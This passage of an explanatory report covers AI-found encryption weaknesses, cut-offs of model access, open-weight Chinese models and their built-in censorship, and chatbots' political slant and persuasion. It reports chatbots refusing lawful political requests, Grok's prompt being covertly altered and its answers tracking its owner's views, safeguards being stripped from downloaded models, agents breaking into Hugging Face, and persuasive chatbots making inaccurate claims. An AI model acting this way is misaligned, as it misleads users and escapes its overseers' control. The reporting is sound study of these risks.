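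These findings are separate from the cryptography results that Anthropic has published. In July Anthropic described improved attacks on a proposed post-quantum signature system and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November it published papers on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several post-quantum systems. One describes a new attack on certain lattices that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed those results and remained confident in its standards. Any cryptographer can download the lattice papers and look for mistakes, but for the unpublished findings cryptographers have to rely on assurances from the companies and governments involved.

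Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The centre had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. So the companies knew first, then the US government, then at least one close ally. A government without such an intelligence partnership may have learned only what newspapers reported.

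### How long a secret protects people

The case for secrecy is that repairs take time. If the companies had published their methods in the summer, an attacker could have started work on an attack the next day, while a bank would have needed months or years to replace its encryption. The delay also harmed ordinary users less than it might seem, because the remedy was already public. A bank can adopt NIST's standards without understanding the weakness.

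But secrecy only works until someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that an outside group finds the weakness for itself. The chance that the secret survives for n months is then

0.97ⁿ.

Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own changes within about seven months, and would have an 81% chance of doing so before the secret gets out. Britain has given its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, about 49 months away, and the secret would have only a 22% chance of lasting that long. The 3% monthly chance of discovery is invented for illustration, but at any constant rate the secret protects those who can change quickly much better than those who cannot. The true figure is probably not tiny for a group with a comparable model, since two companies found weaknesses separately in the same period, but it may be very small for anyone else.

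Secrecy also does not protect messages that an enemy has already copied. Sabin reports that the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. If a diplomatic cable copied in 2026 must stay secret until 2040, the ministry that sent it cannot protect that copy by changing its encryption in 2027.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, wants careful disclosure without a slowdown in research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry, peer review and attempts to break it. She also doubts that anyone can contain a mathematical discovery within a few laboratories or one country. If she is right, an American pause would leave adversaries free to find the same weakness while defenders stopped looking. Goldwasser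 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in more cryptography, but her argument about rival researchers holds regardless.

The cryptographer Matthew Green gave a related reason for welcoming AI code-breaking in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July. Engineers are now choosing new encryption methods, so it is a good time to find out which are weak. If researchers find a flaw while a standard is still a proposal, they could spare every bank from replacing its encryption a second time ten years later.

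Officials who fear theft can reasonably reply to Goldwasser that a finished attack stored on a company's computers is easier to steal than to invent, and that every further month of research may create more to steal. Her argument is therefore weaker the further rivals are from making the same discovery without theft. Only intelligence agencies have much evidence about how far behind rivals are, and they have reasons not to share it.

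Neither side has much to offer a state that cannot protect itself. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse, and people with reputable services and automatic updates will get the improvement without doing anything. Suppose a poorer country's tax office runs on old servers that no longer receive updates. Publishing the weakness would expose the office at once, and keeping it secret would only postpone the danger unless somebody paid for new servers. The office needs money and engineers, and it cannot work out which systems to replace first unless somebody names the affected algorithms.

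### What international rules could do

The UN already has a norm on reporting vulnerabilities. In 2015 a group of governmental experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' conduct online, and the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by them. Under one of them, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. In 2021 a later group advised states to consider impartial legal frameworks for deciding what to do with vulnerabilities.

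By that standard, the United States did reasonably well in December. The companies reported their discoveries, and the government publicly recommended a remedy that any country can use. But the norm sets no deadline and does not specify which governments should be told first. It also applies only to states, so a company that finds a weakness has no obligation under it to a foreign government.

The norm also leaves room for a conflict of interest. The NSA advises Americans on protecting their secrets and also tries to read those of other countries. A weakness in encryption that foreigners still use helps with the second job until they repair it. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which is some evidence that it did not fully exploit this opportunity. Still, a rule with a deadline would be more reassuring than the agency's good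 behaviour on one occasion.

States could agree to give advance notice to every government whose systems are at risk, but the secret might leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 86% with all 193 members of the UN. Sending everyone the details of an attack would therefore be reckless. It would be much safer to send everyone a list of the kinds of equipment to replace, in order of urgency, and keep the method within a small group. Even this list would give an attacker some hints, so states would still need to time it carefully. The encryption case suits this approach unusually well because a remedy already existed. With a newly found software flaw, governments might have to wait for the maker to fix it.

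Guaranteed access for defenders would deal with the problem ENISA faced. Governments could agree on a list of national cybersecurity agencies, hospitals' security teams and similar bodies that keep access to a model when others lose it. A company cannot make this guarantee alone, because its own government can override it, as Canada discovered within weeks of receiving Mythos. The company's home state would have to make the guarantee, perhaps as a standing exception in its export rules.

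It would be hard to decide who counts as a defender. The same ministry may run a country's emergency response team and its hackers, and both would use the model in much the same way. One way to reduce the risk would be for a trusted laboratory to run the model on software an agency submits and return only a list of repairs. If the laboratory checked that the software was the agency's own, the agency could not use the model against a neighbour's systems. But the laboratory would learn where the agency's weak points were, and some governments might rather leave a flaw undiscovered than let foreigners know about it. A model that a country can download and run itself avoids this problem and would keep working if outside access were shut off, though it will usually be weaker.

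A notice period before a shutdown would be easier for the United States to accept. In June customers lost both models within hours of the government's letter. Thirty days' notice would let a hospital move its work to another supplier, and would give the company time to separate foreign accounts from American ones if the order required it. A government would reasonably insist on an exception for emergencies, since a malicious user could spend the month exploiting a faulty safeguard. The government might then call every case an emergency, though a duty to explain the decision afterwards to the affected governments would discourage that somewhat.

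The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union offers a modest precedent. It allows a member state to suspend international services if it immediately notifies the other members through the union's secretary-general. A similar rule for AI would have given Canada and the EU an official account of the June order and someone to question about it, though it would not have stopped the order. The public had only a company's statement about a letter without details.

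The United States has few reasons to accept limits on its export controls, and the General Assembly cannot impose them. The main reason to accept them is commercial. If foreign governments expect to lose access to American models without warning, they will spend more on alternatives, even inferior ones. That gives American companies a reason to lobby for guarantees, and Anthropic's public objection in June shows that a company may be willing to oppose its own government on this issue.

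Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her country to be able to shut out an AI company's models in an emergency. In an interview at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, she agreed that a company should pay when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. Asked whether Barbados also needed a "kill switch" for the company's models, she said yes, and that the ability to stop had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

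A contract could give Barbados that right over models its ministries buy, and the government could order local banks to stop using a model. These powers would help if a system began paying benefits to the wrong people or leaking their records. They would not stop an agent that an attacker runs from another country, because the attacker has signed no contract with Barbados. To stop that agent, Mottley would need help from the company that makes the model or from the government of the country where the company is based.

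Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a seller that dislikes the condition can afford to lose the sale. Caribbean states that bought together and used the same contract would be harder to refuse. They would also need a second supplier or a local model to take over, because a government that depends on an AI system will hesitate to switch it off if that would force its offices to close.

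## Models that anyone can download

A government that fears losing access to a foreign model can keep a substitute on its own machines by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Many companies now publish such models, and the strongest come from China.

### What a download contains

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sorts models into four grades of openness and rates how much control each gives to outsiders.

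| Grade | What the maker publishes | Outsiders' control |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing substantial | None |
| Open-weight | The finished parameters | Medium |
| Open-source | The parameters and some of what produced them, such as training data | Medium to high |
| Openly developed | The whole process, with outsiders taking part | Maximum |

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it and change its behaviour with further training, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or see which documents it was trained on. With an open-source model that includes its training data, they could count how many documents came from government newspapers. Open development, which the panel describes as rare, would let them object while the maker was still choosing the documents.

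A downloaded model runs without contacting its maker, so the American order of June 2026 would not have affected a copy on a ministry's own server. A government could order the maker, or Hugging Face, the American platform that hosts many of these files, to stop offering new downloads, but existing copies would keep working. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this permanence as a benefit, since users can build on a model that no provider will alter or retire.

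Running a downloaded model on one's own computers can also keep questions private. A hospital that does this sends no patient notes to the model's maker. But DeepSeek and other makers also sell the same models as online services, and customers who use those services send every question to the company.

### DeepSeek and its successors

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. NIST (2025) reported that by September, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000%.

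People may download a model and never use it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely too sweeping. They see a real change, however, in GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two models from the summer of 2026 that can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's fast revenue growth.

The GLM models come from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after the American order. The model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai with GLM-5.3 in August.

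The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months examining why American companies adopt downloadable Chinese models. Their Republican chairs reported in November that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely such models have spread.

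The chairs compare this to Huawei, whose cheap network equipment Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is partly right, because models can also be hard to replace. DoorDash thinks it would need six months to replace one that is part of a larger system. But Alibaba cannot switch off the copy on Airbnb's servers, and the chairs accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

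A developer that gives one model away can still withhold the next. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Airbnb could keep using its current Qwen model after either change, but a rival with a newer model might soon offer better service. American companies may also have some power over future Chinese models. The House report attributes much of China's progress to answers that Chinese developers collected from American models through fraudulent accounts. If that is right, better protection of the American models would also slow progress on China's open models.

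### How far behind the best closed models

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, evaluators give both the same tests. They find the first closed model that scored as well as the open one and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open-weight models of early 2026 were four months behind on average. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in the summer, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months.

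Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Models may have seen published questions in training, which can raise their scores without making them equally good at new questions. CAISI also found a wider gap on an unpublished test. On a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The two tests require different skills, so familiarity with the questions may not fully explain the wider gap.

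All these figures also measure the lag from the day a closed model became public. OpenAI and Anthropic found the encryption weaknesses with models they had not released, so open-weight models trail the best existing models by more than the published lag.

A lag of a few months can matter a lot for the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

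### What it costs to run one

The file may be free, but it has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The memory needed, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 320 gigabytes. One of the best consumer graphics cards has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need more than ten of them to hold both the model and the conversation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, which would fill about ten of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips.

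Rounding the parameters more coarsely saves memory. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 74 billion parameters takes up less than 20 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card, but it loses some quality. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year earlier or less. A village school with one good computer can therefore run a model roughly as good as last year's best, while a ministry that wants this year's best open model for thousands of staff needs a small data centre and people to run it.

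Renting is cheaper at first. AISI estimated that one long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But a ministry that rents from DeepSeek gives up the privacy and permanent access that a downloaded model offers. It could instead run the model on rented chips at Amazon or Microsoft. That would protect the ministry from the Chinese developer, but the United States could still order the cloud company to cut it off.

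### Censorship inside the file

Chinese rules require public AI services to follow "core socialist values" and forbid them to undermine national unity. These rules affect how models answer. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere and found that the Chinese ones refused far more often.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what triggers refusals. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. The requests in each set differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. Asked in English, four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the democracy and 28.5% of those about the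 invented place. Moonshot's Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it directed the user to official channels.

The models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about people acting together than about criticism. American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy, so some of this caution is not unique to Chinese companies. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models refused outright less often but dodged more often, in 23% of answers compared with 2% in English.

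*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts on request. All the Chinese models except GLM-5.2 agreed 55 to 78 percentage points less often to write posts making factual criticisms of China than posts making comparable harmless claims. The exception shows that a Chinese model doesn't have to behave this way.

Neither experiment shows how much of the censorship is in the downloadable model, because a company that hosts a model can add its own filters. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek's online service with copies run locally, and the results suggest that training put much of R1's censorship into the model itself. *R1dacted* (2025), which collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censors, found that the censorship partly carries over to smaller models trained on R1's answers. Users may therefore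 encounter it in products that don't carry DeepSeek's name.

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compares a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a copy that other users had edited to stop it refusing to answer. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, ran the models on one consumer graphics card to avoid hosting services' filters. The edited copy answered every question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but it still agreed in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. On a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's), the edit raised the model's scores by only 0.21 to 0.34.

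Four sentences of standing instructions then raised the edited copy's score to at least 0.93. This is good for a Taiwanese user, but it also means that whoever writes the instructions can move the model's answers almost from one end of the scale to the other.

American models can have the same problem. Ko gave Nvidia's Bolt the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability that Bolt answered yes was 0.91 in the simplified characters used in mainland China and 0.06 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. In 740,000 web documents, text about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters. The association may come from such text, although Bolt's later training also used data generated with Chinese models.

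Further training can remove much of the censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups trained R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, which reduced political refusals without damaging its reasoning. But the censorship can return when a retrained model is compressed. The American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it described as free of censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found ten sensitive topics that this model refused after compression to 8 bits, though it had refused none of them before. Perplexity's own online service was using the compressed version. A government that retrains a model should therefore test the exact version its offices will run, and the offices with the least money are the most likely to need a compressed one.

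### Attackers and defenders

Criminals can download the same file as a hospital, and they benefit just as much because nobody can watch how they use it or take it away. The maker of a closed model can look for suspicious requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The UN panel calls these powers insufficient at present, but it says the makers of models in any of the more open grades have almost no ability to limit misuse. The House report estimates that someone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An attacker may not need to remove them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build attacks on software when the request gave no malicious purpose.

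There is some evidence of harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited in the House report, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A skilled attacker might have succeeded without the model, so the case is stronger evidence that the model was used than that the attack depended on it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release.

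The speed of this spread also limits what Anthropic's Project Glasswing could achieve. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as the Mythos preview from five months earlier. Epoch AI's broader comparison suggests a slightly longer lag. On either estimate, defenders had about half a year, and the Nairobi clinic with a fifteen-year-old database may not have known in that time that the database needed checking.

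Defenders of open models reply that the clinic could now check the database's code. A local engineer can run GLM-5.3 on it without sending the code abroad or waiting for Anthropic to choose the clinic as a partner. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

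Delangue's company, Hugging Face, hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest, but his example is real. However, Hugging Face has some of the world's best AI engineers. One capable criminal with a downloaded model can attack a thousand clinics, while each clinic needs somebody to defend it. Papadatos therefore seems right about clinics and small ministries, at least until somebody pays for their defence. No one has published a count of attacks that open models enabled or prevented, which would be better evidence than these single cases.

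The other reply, that open models limit domination, has stronger evidence. ENISA could not have lost a model on its own servers the way it lost access to Mythos. A country rarely needs the model that is best at breaking into browsers, and it can protect itself against most of the damage from a cut-off with one that translates, summarises and writes ordinary software well.

Makers could therefore delay the release of models with dangerous new abilities and release the rest immediately. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, holding back its parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Two weeks gives a hospital very little time to prepare, and a delay of several months would have done little harm to most other users. But skill at writing software and skill at attacking it tend to improve together, so a long delay would also hold back some of the most useful models.

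### What governments have agreed

The UN's members support open models in general terms. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, which counts open AI models, open-source software, open data and open standards as digital public goods. To qualify, each must respect privacy and applicable international law and do no harm. Governments committed to developing and sharing safe and secure open models by 2030. They also promised partnerships to give developing countries more access to open models, training data and compute.

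The compact is not binding and doesn't specify how open a model must be. Its condition about harm is also hard to apply to a model that can both translate a vaccination leaflet and attack a bank, and the compact creates no body to decide such cases. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, exempts the makers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless a model poses a systemic risk. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk leave out open ones.

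Political pressure could still make a government stop using an open model it has already downloaded. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition with China. A small state might then give up the Chinese model GLM to keep American aid or chips, even though nobody could delete its copy.

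A publicly funded model would give such a state another option. In *Democratic Governance Of AI Systems And Datasets*, Warso and Tarkowski propose that the G7 countries provide computing power, training data and open-source AI as public goods. Apertus is a small Swiss example, released in 2025 by two public universities and the national supercomputing centre with its training code and a detailed account of its data. A researcher who finds a bias in a model like this can look for its source in the training data, whereas Ko could only infer the source. The governments funding the model could also commit to releasing later versions, which Z.ai's customers cannot count on. Those governments might try to slant the model, but outsiders would be much more likely to catch them.

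Such a model would probably be weaker than Z.ai's or Moonshot's, since those companies have more money and experience. This would make it safer to release, because a criminal who can already download GLM-5.3 would gain little from a weaker model. It may still be good enough for a tax office that needs to answer letters, though the office would need chips to run it. If several countries shared a data centre to run the model, they would have to agree on who could read the questions users sent and who could cut off a member's access.

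## Who decides what chatbots tell their users

A company that runs its own chatbot, unlike the maker of a downloaded model, can keep changing what the chatbot tells all its users, who may never find out. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so the companies behind a few popular chatbots have a great deal of power over what people are told.

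### How a company sets an answer

When a user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the retirement age, the company that makes it has already influenced the reply in four ways. It chose the training data, from which the model learned the arguments and the words people use for them. In post-training, which follows general training, it rewarded some kinds of answer and discouraged others. This largely determines whether the model recommends a policy, lists both sides or declines to answer. The company also wrote the system prompt, instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that users normally don't see. Finally, it decided how the chatbot searches the web, which affects whether the latest figures come from a trade union or a bank.

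Retraining a chatbot on new data or redoing its post-training takes time, skilled staff and computers, but an employee can rewrite its system prompt in minutes. Ko's test on Taiwan showed how much a few sentences can change a chatbot's answers. Search can also slant answers without anyone at the company intending it. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press-freedom group RSF found chatbots passing on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets.

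### Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on his social network, X. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

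On 14 May someone altered the prompt again, and Grok began making racially charged statements on X. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

In July xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Grok also posted antisemitic remarks that month, which xAI blamed on a prompt that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noticed that these words were missing from xAI's published prompt history. Staff were copying the prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public record depended on someone remembering to update it.

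Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a contentious question. xAI explained that when users asked what Grok thought, the model inferred that it should agree with its maker and searched for its maker's opinions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The company changed the prompt to stop this. If this explanation is right, a chatbot's answers can reflect its owner's politics even if nobody instructed it to do so.

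The New York Times put 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation to Grok under the successive prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Some of the changes followed Musk's public complaints about Grok's answers. The test is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can shift a chatbot's politics, but the answers that moved left suggest Musk had only rough control over the direction.

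### Two models before the 2026 midterms

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the American midterm elections. It used the interface for software developers, with web search switched on, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok chose Republicans in 92% of races and GPT chose Democrats in 97%.

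These percentages leave out refusals and votes for minor candidates. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. Each model gave 1,437 responses, three for each of 479 races. GPT refused 313 times and chose a Democrat 1,082 times, or 75% of the total. Grok refused 375 times and chose a Republican 952 times, or 66%. Even with refusals counted, both models heavily favored one party, and neither had asked what the voter cared about.

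Search may explain much of Grok's result. Its searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. This run changed both the question and the search setting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of search. The researchers also found that some of Grok's queries contained extra instructions hidden from users, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

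OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ChatGPT, which refused the same question. Grok's consumer app also refused it. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that, according to Parikh, simple rewording got both apps to recommend much the same candidates as in the test. Сизов also cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for information about the election, so the direct effect on the midterms was probably small. However, other companies build products on the developer interface, and their customers may not know which model is answering.

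### How far a conversation can move someone

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

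For their most successful kind of post-training, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. Post-training made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases. For example, instructing a model to argue with facts and evidence raised the average shift in opinion from 8.34 points to 10.60, an increase of 27%.

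Larger models were more persuasive too, but ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Giving the model information about the participant, such as age or party, added less than half a point on average. The fear of arguments tailored to each voter therefore looks exaggerated, at least for these models.

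The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. The researchers had a model rate 466,769 claims from the conversations, checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, and found 81% of the claims accurate. But when they instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods produced a shift of 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

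The number of claims a chatbot made mattered most for persuasion, and a chatbot that makes 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of true ones. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues expect powerful organisations with the best post-training to gain an advantage, but their results also suggest that less powerful groups could benefit. Using a second model's predictions raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from the previous August. A village party that can't afford an advertising agency could run such a model, but so could a fraudster or a foreign government that wanted to avoid a large company's safeguards.

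A companion experiment in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. Two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to AIhub. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, and reports larger effects before elections in Canada and Poland in 2025.

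### From paid experiments to ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had signed up for a survey and expected to do a task. They kept talking longer than they had to, for seven turns when two were enough to earn the fee, but few people at home choose to argue with a party's chatbot after work. A campaign's average effect on the electorate is roughly

share of voters reached × average shift in each.

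If 1% of voters talk with a chatbot and move 3.9 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.04 points. An advertisement that reaches half the electorate and moves each viewer by 1 point shifts the average by 0.5 points, more than twelve times as much. Chen and colleagues, whose experiments PsyPost describes, also concluded that political chatbots have limited influence because it is hard to get people to engage with them.

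Chatbots' persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, but in a real campaign those people would have heard the other side's arguments in the meantime. No field study yet seems to have followed ordinary chatbot users through an election.

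The biggest advantage a company with a popular chatbot has over a political campaign is that it doesn't have to recruit an audience. But people use the chatbot for things like recipes or help with a letter, and would probably leave if it kept lecturing them about taxes. The company could more easily slant its answers to the political questions they already ask. The experiments provide little evidence of how well this would work, because their chatbots argued openly for one side.

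Chatbots can also make voters better informed. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, some of whom used an AI guide built on data from the nonpartisan website Ballotpedia. Voters who used the guide reported less hostility towards the other party and chose candidates closer to their own policy views than voters who used their usual sources. The guide's makers ran the experiment, but they rightly compared the guide with what voters would otherwise have read.

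People who consult several chatbots are harder to mislead. Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of Convovo's races, so anyone who asked both would have seen that something was wrong. But few people seem to check. The US government has claimed that consumers accept over 90% of AI answers without checking them, a figure The New Republic traces to Anthropic's research on its own users.

### Chatbots as a source of news

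In 2026, 10% of people surveyed around the world used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% called AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reports no increase in Britain or the United States. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. A company that slants its chatbot can therefore influence which news sources people believe, as well as what they read.

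The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with 22 of them in 18 countries to study the quality of chatbots' answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists assessed replies in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters compete with these products for audiences, and the companies have since replaced the models, so 45% may be too high for late 2026.

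In June 2026 researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested newer models on voting in ten American states. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, report that 29% of English answers to practical questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter. Only 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. The researchers chose states with recent legal changes and disputes, where mistakes are more likely. When they asked leading questions based on false claims about elections, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

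Publishers fear that people who read a chatbot's summary won't visit the newspaper that paid for the reporting. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 27 countries, 4% of people said they often or always click through from chatbots to the original story, compared with 19% from search engines. But the chatbot figure is low mainly because only 9% of people used chatbots for news at all. Nearly half of those users said they often or always click through.

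Users may also exaggerate how often they click. Publishers' traffic records would be better evidence than a survey. If the loss of traffic is large, chatbots will eventually have less reporting to summarise, and small newspapers with few subscribers will probably close first.

### What a ruling group would do with cheap persuasion

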